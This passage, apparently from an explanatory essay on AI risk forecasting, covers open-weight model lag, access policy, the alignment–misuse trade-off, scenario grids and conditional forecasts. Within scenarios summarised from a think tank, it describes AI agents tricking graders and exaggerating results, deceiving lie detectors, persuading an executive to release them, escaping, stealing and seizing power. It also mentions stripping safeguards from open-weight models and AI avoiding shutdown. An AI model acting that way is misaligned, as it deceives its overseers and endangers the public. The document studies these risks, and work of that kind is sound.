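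Restrictions on a closed model therefore lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. The time until that happens is the open-weight lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic delayed wide access to its Mythos model by four months in 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). With a three-month lag, a criminal could have downloaded a comparable model before the delay ended.

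But the lag in a particular dangerous skill can be very different from the average lag on general tests. An open-weight model might match a closed one at mathematics and still be a year behind in virology. The lag also depends partly on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. The same Russian report says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries less about lost sales than about copies that have a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

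An open-weight model can have safeguards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests on average and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the model as released, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to refuse less.

### Why access policy pulls both ways

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to prevent coups by sharing their strongest systems with several groups that can check one another. But a company trying to prevent mass harm would keep those systems away from as many people as possible. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two aims conflict.

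Suppose that each group with access has a 0.1% chance per year of causing mass harm. Each also has a 5% chance per year of trying to seize power, and each rival with access has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. If all these chances are independent, the yearly risks are:

| Groups with access | Risk of a successful coup | Risk of mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
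| 1,000 | Close to 0 | 63% |

Ten groups is the safest of these four options, but that depends on the rivals' ability to stop a coup. If they never could, ten groups would mean ten possible plotters, and the risk of a coup would be 40%. Sharing access therefore helps only if the other groups have enough computing power, information and legal authority to use it to stop a coup.

A policy can reduce the conflict by setting different rules for different skills. To resist a coup, a legislature needs help with strategy, law and computer security, but not with dangerous viruses. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a test built on this idea. The test's 542 prompts fall into three tiers: ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about, riskier research for verified scientists, and a narrow set of topics that SecureBio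 thinks developers should restrict.

Drawing these lines is difficult. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its Fable 5 model to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so a test at launch may not show how the model behaves three months later.

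Other barriers could make wide access less dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND recommends combining limits on access with screening for precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Some of these would still work against a person with an open-weight model, because that person would need to buy materials.

Access tiers do much less to prevent a coup, because the company that assigns them has unrestricted access. Anthropic's verification programmes may keep Mythos away from criminals, but they do not constrain a senior employee. Reducing both dangers would require an outside body that can inspect how the company's leaders use its models.

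### Does better alignment make misuse more likely?

Access is dangerous only if the system does what people tell it to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that research on alignment may therefore increase the risk of misuse while it reduces the risk of AI takeover. They write about AGI, but define it as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, which is close to superintelligence. Their argument has five premises:

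1. A system this capable could overpower the rest of humanity.
2. An aligned system pursues the goals of some group of people, such as its designers or users.
3. Such a system gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside that group.
4. Some of the people who direct it, or who can force others to direct it for them, would use it to dominate everyone else.
5. Without alignment they could not do so, because a system that ignored their goals would not carry out a long plan for them.

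Alignment therefore makes this kind of catastrophe possible. A misaligned system is hardly safer, because it might seize power for itself in pursuit of almost any goal.

Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned system would seek that much power. It might do better to specialise, or it might act on habits from its training rather than pursue a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that taking over would require very little of a vastly superior system, and that habits learned because they are useful could include seeking power. They accept that a system with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, might be less dangerous than one with the goal of maximising pleasure without limit. If most misaligned systems were harmless, alignment would prevent fewer catastrophes and its effect on misuse would matter more.

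A more direct objection is that developers could align a system with everyone, leaving no outsiders for it to mistreat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree and conclude that nothing in the concept of alignment makes misuse more likely. Whether alignment does so in practice depends on developers' techniques. In one common technique, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models helpful and honest, and to make them refuse dangerous requests. These aims can conflict, and users exploit the conflict to get around the refusals. A designer, or a thief with a copy of the weights, can use the same technique to train the model towards new goals. The inventors of a related method acknowledged in 2022 that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

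A superhuman system with the goal of preventing misuse would presumably be good at it, but its developers may fail to give it that goal and only manage to make it follow instructions. They may also choose to stop there. Customers prefer an assistant that does what they ask, and many safety researchers want AI that people can correct after building it, although this would also let a dictator change it to suit himself.

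The danger also depends on whether the system's goals change when people's goals do. Suppose a president is a committed democrat in January and decides in June to cancel the election. A system that kept his January values would refuse to help, while one that follows his current wishes would obey. But the first system would also refuse if he had changed his mind for good reasons, and by then it would be misaligned with him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current techniques produce.

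Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument supports the claim that alignment increases the risk of misuse, but it doesn't estimate by how much, and they say alignment may well be worth the added risk. Comparing an aligned system with one that nobody can direct also makes alignment look worse than it is, since the undirected system might kill everyone without any person intending it. The more practical conclusion is that developers should combine alignment with measures that reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, or reduce one without increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest less racing between developers, outside risk assessments before release, and research on making a model's behaviour harder to subvert.

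They are less sure about releasing model weights. Publishing them helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from monopolising powerful AI, but it also lets malicious users retrain the model.

Whom a system is aligned with matters as much as how well the alignment works. Military AI that refuses unlawful orders from anyone would reduce the risk of a coup, and it would require better alignment techniques than AI that simply obeys its commander. It would protect citizens only as long as the commander could not have it retrained. An army using such systems would therefore need a rule that no single office, including the president's, can authorise changes to them.

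## Sets of scenarios built from a grid of variables

Takeover scenarios mostly vary the speed of takeoff, while misuse scenarios vary who can use the strongest systems. In reality both could change at once, and the effect of one may depend on the other. Some researchers therefore build a grid. They list the values each variable could take and consider the combinations, instead of following one path as *AI 2027* does. Two variables with two values each give four scenarios:

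| | A few people can use the strongest systems | Anyone can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff lasts one year | One company gains enormous power before a parliament can pass a law | Attackers gain dangerous skills before defenders have prepared |
| Takeoff lasts ten years | Legislators have time to put inspectors into the company | New dangers arrive slowly enough for people to build some defences |

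Wide access looks much safer in the slow row than in the fast one, which someone studying access alone would miss. Researchers call this an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Convergence Analysis gives an example from a 3×3 grid of three AGI arrival dates and three levels of alignment difficulty. Someone worried about AI would normally prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but if alignment turned out easy, AI might do so much good that the earlier date would be better.

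### How quickly a grid grows

The number of combinations is found by multiplying together the number of values each variable can take, so it soon becomes too large for anyone to think through. Convergence Analysis puts the limit at around four to six variables. Its example is a paper by Hua and Belfield on whether the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Four of their variables have three values each: the most important input to AI progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of leading developers. A fifth has six values, which describe whether the developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield assessed the law under each variable separately, which kept the work manageable but hid most interaction effects.

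Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 variables. Four of them have four values and ten have three, which makes

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544

combinations. (They report 47 values in total, although these numbers add up to 46.) Someone who assessed one combination a minute, without sleeping, would need about 29 years.

### General morphological analysis, step by step

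General morphological analysis makes a large grid manageable by having people judge pairs of values instead of whole combinations. If two values cannot both be true, every combination that contains them is impossible. The 46 values form only 981 pairs across different variables, which a small group could check in a few days. The method has four steps:

1. List the variables and the values that each could take.
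2. Judge whether each pair of values from different variables is consistent.
3. Delete every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.
4. Group the remaining combinations into a few clusters, and write a scenario for each.

Suppose that takeoff lasts either one year or ten. Either one developer has the strongest systems, several do, or anyone can download them. There is either no oversight or an international inspectorate that can switch off any system. Governments would need three years from the start of takeoff to set up the inspectorate. These variables give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations.

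Two pairs of values are inconsistent. A one-year takeoff would end before the inspectorate existed, which rules out three combinations, one for each value of access. Inspectors also could not switch off every copy of a system that anyone can download, which rules out two combinations, one for each length of takeoff. One combination contains both pairs, so the analyst deletes four combinations and eight remain.

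| Access | One year, no oversight | One year, inspectorate | Ten years, no oversight | Ten years, inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Possible | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Several developers | Possible | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Anyone | Possible | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

The analyst might then group the eight by column and write three scenarios: a fast takeoff without oversight, a slow one without oversight, and a slow one with inspectors. Another analyst might group them by access, since the method doesn't determine which differences matter most.

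Deleting a pair makes the strong claim that its two values can't occur together. If a frightening incident led governments to set up the inspectorate in three months, the deleted column would include some of the most hopeful futures in the grid.

### Four scenarios from a survey

A morphological analysis usually relies on one small group of experts. Kilian and colleagues, who worked at America's National Intelligence University, thought AI was too contested for that. They sent a survey to AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, to machine learning researchers, to groups that study AI risk, and to analysts of emerging technology, some of them in defence and intelligence. They also recruited people through alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 responses on how likely each value was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Many people found impact harder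 to judge.

Respondents gave the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, to a fast takeoff, which the survey defined as a jump from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. They gave a fast takeoff only 45 for likelihood. An AI arms race scored 86 for impact and 67 for likelihood, and AI that seeks influence scored 84 and 65.

The researchers then scored each pair of values by averaging their individual scores. For example, AGI had a likelihood of 51 and a competitive takeoff had 55, so the pair scored 53. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they sorted the remaining 1,120 with k-means, an algorithm that puts items with similar scores into a chosen number of groups. This gave four groups. The researchers matched the values to these groups and wrote a narrative for each.

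| Scenario | How advanced AI arrives | Main risk | Consequences for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, after about 2062, through new methods found by an individual or a small group | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | Countries turn inward and have to balance cyber offence against defence |
| Accelerating Change | Between about 2042 and 2062, as large companies and blocs of countries compete | Social change too fast for institutions | Power shifts from states to companies |
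| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Between about 2042 and 2062, as many limited systems learn to work together | Networks that organise themselves around the wrong goals | People have to control a whole network instead of one system |
| Emergence | Before about 2042, in a sudden jump during an arms race, outside the West | Misaligned systems that seek power | A secretive company or state programme has the system and may lose control of it |

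These scenarios cover a useful range of dangers, but the calculation behind them is weak. The scores do not behave like probabilities. AGI with a competitive takeoff scores 53, but two things together cannot be more likely than the less likely one alone, which scores 51. The likelihoods for the three timelines also add up to 151%, although only one timeline can be right.

The bigger problem is that Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each value independently, so nobody was asked whether, for example, a fast takeoff would make an arms race more likely. They looked for such links in the correlations between scores, but scores can be correlated without one development causing the other. K-means then grouped pairs with similar scores, whether or not the values made sense together. This may be why Accelerating Change combines intense competition between blocs with improving safety standards.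 Kilian and colleagues welcome such combinations because other scenarios seldom include them.

The clusters are also only as good at predicting the future as the expert forecasts that went into them, as Convergence Analysis points out, and Kilian and colleagues themselves describe the record of AI predictions as poor. Respondents considered 20 to 40 years the most likely timeline, and three of the four scenarios put advanced AI after 2042. If the respondents' timelines were too long, all three scenarios are late for the same reason, so their agreement about the date is not extra evidence for it.

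A different panel might produce different clusters. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) warns that small, hand-picked groups can reflect majority opinion or group dynamics instead of the full range of expert views. It proposes having one language model simulate the whole panel and demonstrates the method on Germany's energy transition. That would make panels cheaper, but the simulated experts would all share one model's blind spots.

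### Five scenarios and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, relied more on discussion and less on calculation for its project *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The two main variables are whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete.

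| Scenario | Progress | One ending | Alternative ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | A bright winter: investors leave, but cheap and useful AI spreads | Decentralised mayhem: hackers use an open-weight model without its safeguards |
| Big AI | Gradual | The agent economy: AI takes over much office work, and a European rival keeps some competition alive | Silicon blackmail: American firms use Europe's dependence to fight its regulations |
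| Diplomacy | Fast | Licensed utopia: a treaty allows a few closely inspected companies to build advanced AI | Unstable pause: alignment research falls behind and America and China resume their race |
| Arms race | Fast | Multipolar world: three blocs keep an uneasy peace | Hot war: China invades Taiwan and largely automated forces fight |
| Take-off | Fast | The cognitive revolution: AI runs a rich world, and people choose to slow down | Loss of control: AI systems seize power |

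The five scenarios do not fit neatly into a 2×2 grid because CFG started from a larger one. Three of them have fast progress, and in Big AI the "dominant actor" is a group of five companies. CFG listed 25 variables and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a treaty limits development. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

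They dropped the speed of AI adoption as a variable because they thought it depended largely on capability and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, since they expect adoption to be slow even when AI methods improve quickly. Without this variable, it is hard to find a future in the set where AI is very capable but few organisations use it.

The researchers then deleted combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, which removes a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations. They also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this because they thought misuse mattered more for policy, not because they considered these futures unlikely, so the set is not evidence that open-weight models usually lead to disaster. CFG's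 notation for this exclusion describes the opposite case, open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, so applying it literally would delete the futures the researchers wanted to keep.

They grouped what remained into ten narratives and revised them with about 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. They decided not to give any probabilities.

### A gradual path and a fast path

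Plateau and Take-off both begin in mid-2025. In both, companies train AI agents by trial and error with automated graders, and the agents learn to satisfy or trick the graders instead of doing the work well.

In Plateau this flaw keeps AI weak. Every kind of task needs its own grader, and agents trained to fool one grader do not become good at anything else. Companies also run out of high-quality data, while a trade war and an economic downturn discourage investors. By the end of 2026, companies are compressing their models to run on phones. In early 2027 FrontierAI, the leading developer, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, with five times the computing power used for any public model.

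The branch point is whether this training run succeeds, and success leads to the worse ending. If it fails, AI companies lose much of their value, but doctors, programmers and schools have time to learn what the existing systems are good for. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar open-weight model four months later. By December 2027 a group of researchers has removed the open model's safeguards without making it less capable. Ransomware then paralyses retailers and local governments, and governments ban the open release of large models, too late to recall this one.

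In Take-off the same flaw does not stop progress. Companies have models grade one another against written criteria, which works even for tasks without a single right answer, and they use the resulting agents for AI research. By mid-2026 this doubles the pace of work on algorithms, although a shortage of chips for experiments limits the overall gain to a factor of 1.5. The agents have also learned to exaggerate their results. In September 2027 a few employees at FrontierAI become suspicious because the systems behave too perfectly. Their lie detectors are inconclusive because they use older models as a baseline, and those may be deceptive too. Managers sideline the employees who complain.

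By the summer of 2028, AI does nearly all of the research at FrontierAI, and the company's system, Pantheon, persuades the chief executive to release it. A Chinese company responds in early 2029 with superintelligent systems and publishes the weights of two of them. Terrorists use one of the two to engineer a virus, and only a rapid lockdown prevents an epidemic. In 2030, executives still approve decisions, but they have learned that overruling the AI is nearly always a mistake.

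The two endings of Take-off then differ in whether most of the systems were ever aligned, which nobody can observe. In the aligned ending, the systems go on serving people reasonably well. In the other, they wait until 2032, kill dozens of leaders with drones and build a joint successor to pursue a compromise among their different goals. People live on in protected zones, but only 220 million are left by 2196.

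Misuse does serious damage on both paths, but only Take-off ends in an AI takeover. In the bad ending of Plateau, governments still have time to build better cyber defences after the attacks begin. In Take-off, the employees' warning in 2027 may be the last good chance to change course, and few people outside the company would understand its importance.

### What a grid gains and loses

A grid's main advantage is that a government can test one policy in several futures, including some that its advisers would never have thought to write. For example, a ban on releasing large open-weight models would help in Decentralised mayhem if it came early enough. In Big AI, America restricts such models for similar reasons, and the restriction strengthens a handful of companies that already dominate the market. Someone who read only one of these scenarios would probably be too confident about the ban's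 effects.

A combination of values describes a state of the world but not the order of events that led to it. CFG ruled out the combination of an arms race and no automated research as unrealistic, because it did not expect governments to make AI a top security priority until research sped up dramatically. Yet in CFG's Arms race scenario, America and China start their secret projects in 2026, more than a year before AI writes most of the software, and the race helps bring about the automation. The scenario therefore seems to pass through the combination that CFG ruled out.

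The order of events also matters in the scenario Diplomacy, in which a system called Nova escapes in 2027, steals about $140,000 and frightens governments into cooperating while people can still shut it down. A grid with one box for "escape" and another for "treaty" would not distinguish this from a world in which the treaty came first and a much stronger system escaped afterwards. Some researchers draw causal diagrams to show which variables affect which others.

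A grid also cannot supply the actors' responses. A "yes" for rivalry between America and China does not determine what China would do if America refused to pause. CFG's researchers first assumed that the arms race would end in war. Their experts replied that the two countries might prefer a long, tense standoff, so the researchers added Multipolar world as a second ending. America refuses to pause in both endings. China then lands troops on Taiwan in the war ending, but in Multipolar world it surrounds the island with ships, which leaves America time to negotiate.

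## Causal maps and conditional forecasts: putting numbers on the branches

CFG gave its ten endings no probabilities, so a government cannot use its scenarios to judge whether a war over Taiwan is more likely than a long standoff. To add probabilities, someone has to break each path into questions and estimate how likely each answer is. The questions for a single path form a chain. When many paths matter, researchers map how the questions affect one another, or ask forecasters which early signs would change their minds.

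### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It estimates the chance that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans.

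| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
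| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

A chain like this lets a critic show exactly where she disagrees. If she gives the third premise an 80% chance, the final probability doubles, while raising the sixth to 100% would hardly change it. But small errors in the same direction compound. Someone who sets each of the six probabilities 10% below its correct value, so that a 50% chance becomes 45%, gets only 53% of the correct final probability.

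The chain also covers only one route. The 5% excludes, for example, a coup by a company head using obedient AI, so it does not estimate the total risk from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object for a similar reason to any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access. People can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, and such a formula would rate that danger as low.

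### Maps with several routes

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2022), by Sam Clarke and colleagues, maps the whole debate over AI risk, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each box contains a hypothesis, such as that AI progress will include a sudden jump, and an arrow means that one hypothesis bears on another. The map runs from general beliefs about AI, through possible routes to very capable machines and the effects of safety research, to the ways people could lose control. The team also began building a software version that accepts probabilities.

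A causal map can show one cause with several effects. For example, a sudden jump in capability might leave less time for safety tests and also lengthen the leading company's lead, and each of these could affect the chance of a takeover. But a map can require many estimates. If five yes-or-no hypotheses bear on a sixth, someone has to estimate the probability of the sixth for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Few people have a separate opinion about each combination, so these maps have been more useful for locating disagreements than for calculating a risk.

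People may also need different causal maps. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of two questions about how well governments handle two crises. Someone who thinks both answers depend on how competent institutions are would learn almost nothing from the second question, while someone who thinks the crises have little in common would need both. They wouldn't discover this difference if they exchanged only their final probabilities.

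The pathway models of 2025 and 2026 describe in more detail how harm would happen, but they give no usable numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* divides each of six dangers into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This helps a company decide where to put a safeguard, but the flowcharts don't include probabilities, so they cannot show whether a safeguard at the first step would do more good than one at the second.

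Sienicki and Sienicki do write formulas. One defines the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Neither quantity in the formula has an agreed measure. A regulator might count a company's safety staff and record its model's score on a hacking test, but she could not subtract one from the other. Sienicki and Sienicki say that G is shorthand and that they do not estimate a probability of extinction. They also point out that a growing gap need not mean that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have had a wide margin.

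Their longer sequence is more useful. It runs from a hazard to real effects, their spread, a failure to intervene, a catastrophe for civilisation, and finally a failure to recover. Many extinction stories skip that last step, even though people are widely scattered and some might survive and rebuild.

### From an expert's worry to a forecasting question

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the few near-term events that would be most informative about the risk of extinction, rather than trying to map every route to it. They worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts useful for policy, and the project ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

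The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000 and AI as the proximate cause. Interviewees then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. They chose the best of these events and gave the estimate they would hold if it happened. Most interviews repeated this for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

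The experts' answers were seldom precise enough to be judged true or false, so a separate team rewrote them. One expert worried that AI would lock people out of control over their own lives, much as a blacklist does. The team turned this into a list of thresholds, any of which would count if reached by 2030. One was AI systems cutting off at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year, and another was AI systems keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. Another expert named the arrival of the kind of system Carlsmith had described. The team turned this into the question of whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed.

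This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, while five colleagues of the researchers guessed which ones experts who were worried about AI would choose. The researchers then ran a slower survey on a shortlist of 15 questions, including two popular ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. The superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions, chosen at random.

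### How much a sign is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 5% chance. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and that catastrophe would have a 20% chance if it did. In 1,000 equally likely futures there are then 50 catastrophes. The sign appears in 100 futures, and 20 of those end in catastrophe. The other 30 catastrophes fall among the 900 futures without the sign, so the chance of catastrophe given no sign is

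(0.05 − 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9 = 3.3%

If the sign appears, her forecast rises by 15 points. If it does not, her forecast falls by about 1.7 points. The expected size of the change is

0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1.7 ≈ 3 points

A sign with only a 1% chance of appearing would be worth 0.3 points, even if it would alarm her just as much. The interviewers therefore asked for events with at least a 10% chance.

McCaslin and colleagues measured the change differently. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the old forecast and q the new one, it is

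q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

They averaged this over the two possible answers, weighted by probability, to get the value of information. On this measure, a move from 0.1% to 1% counts for far more than a move from 50% to 50.9%, which seems right because the first makes the event ten times as likely. They then divided by the value of a perfect oracle, which reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Without this step, a person who is already nearly certain would give every question a low score.

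The sign in the example scores 8.5% on this scale. Scores can look discouragingly small, partly because of the formula. An oracle would change the forecaster's estimate by 9.5 percentage points on average, and the sign would change it by almost a third as much.

Forecasters often found these numbers hard to produce. If someone gives catastrophe a 5% chance, the sign 50%, and catastrophe given the sign 20%, the last two numbers imply a risk of at least 10%, which contradicts the first. Many of the superforecasters' first answers were inconsistent in this way, and the survey software asked them to try again. *The promise of conditional forecasting* treats such conflicts as useful. Its example is an expert who says 10%, thinks through a related event, and finds that her answers imply 13%. That would happen if she gave the event a 20% chance, and catastrophe a 25% chance with it and 10% without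 it. Her first number was probably a guess, and she found out what else she believed by thinking through the event.

### Which questions ranked highest

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 16.8%. The table gives the average scores for the most informative questions.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
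| AI shuts many people out of their money, elections, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Virologists think a small group could soon make an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
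| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters seemed to learn most from visible harm, and the experts from the state of alignment. The ranking is uncertain, because no two questions in either group had significantly different scores after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A single superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row. He thought it only 0.5% likely that AI would shut so many people out, but said this would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. His score for the question was 25%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%.

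The shortlist may also have missed better questions. The five colleagues who stood in for the experts were poor at predicting which questions about 2030 the experts would prefer. The researchers had included one question picked at random from the bottom half of the early rankings, on whether AI would buy over $1 million of goods and services a year by itself. The experts ranked it second among the 2030 questions.

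The comparison with existing forecasting sites is somewhat stronger. For events up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the sites' most popular AI questions, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Popular questions about chess and AI-made films were almost uninformative. This is unsurprising because people on those sites choose questions that interest them, not questions meant to warn of extinction.

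To build a proper tree, the researchers asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. The group's estimate of the probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four bad signs appeared and fall to 0.3 times if none did. The starting value had risen to 0.94%, largely because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2% since the earlier survey, and in a group this small one such change can affect the estimate more than the signs do.

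### Why eight weeks of argument closed so little of the gap

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which eleven domain experts worried about AI worked with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said that the arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates.

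The participants also searched for questions that would bring their views closer together by 2030. For a typical pair who were 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions could be expected to narrow the gap by about 1.2 points.

This is partly because a coherent forecaster's possible future forecasts must average out to her present one, so she cannot expect to become more or less worried. Suppose both camps give a warning sign a 50% chance. If it appeared, the worried group would go from 20% to 25% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.2%. If it did not, they would fall to 15% and 0.04%. The gap between them would be 24.8 points in the first case and 15 in the second, which averages to the current gap of 19.9.

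A question should therefore narrow the gap on average only if the camps disagree about the answer. Suppose the worried group gives the sign a 70% chance of appearing and the sceptics give it 30%. If it appears, the worried group would move to 26% and the sceptics to 0.3%. If it doesn't, they would move to 6% and 0.04%. If the sign's true chance is 50%, halfway between the two estimates, the gap shrinks by about four percentage points on average. The institute found that the camps' expectations for 2030 explained little of their dispute, so it had few such questions to work with.

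The groups disagreed mainly about later decades. Both thought AI would probably beat humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They also gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and events before 2030 could reveal little about the twenty-fifth century.

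They also started from different comparisons. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction is unlikely. The worried group thought of large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several steps. A reader of the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on such arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that people with good forecasting records find unconvincing is probably not good enough. That warning is fair for multi-step arguments like Carlsmith's, although the sceptics earned their good records mostly on questions about the next year or two.

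A few questions did matter to both camps. One of the most important was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A positive result would give the sceptics the real demonstration they wanted, and years without one would reassure the worried group.

### Forecasts for a world of rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is based on a May and June survey in which the panel judged several dangers under two conditions: slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where it can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The survey defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years.

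| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Forecast cybercrime losses are about 50% higher under rapid progress, but the forecast chance of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. Without assuming any particular rate of progress, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050.

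The panel also considered democratic backsliding, which includes the slower versions of the power grabs in misuse scenarios. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian in its index. The median expert put the chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid, and the chance that at least three would at 5%. Some forecasters expected AI to make surveillance, censorship and repression easier.

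With no condition on AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two. How much of the 25% is due to AI can't be inferred from that forecast. A forecaster whose best guess is two might still give four a 15% chance, because democracies have failed without AI.

The exact wording of a forecasting question also matters. The median expert gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

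### Christiano's odds of a takeover

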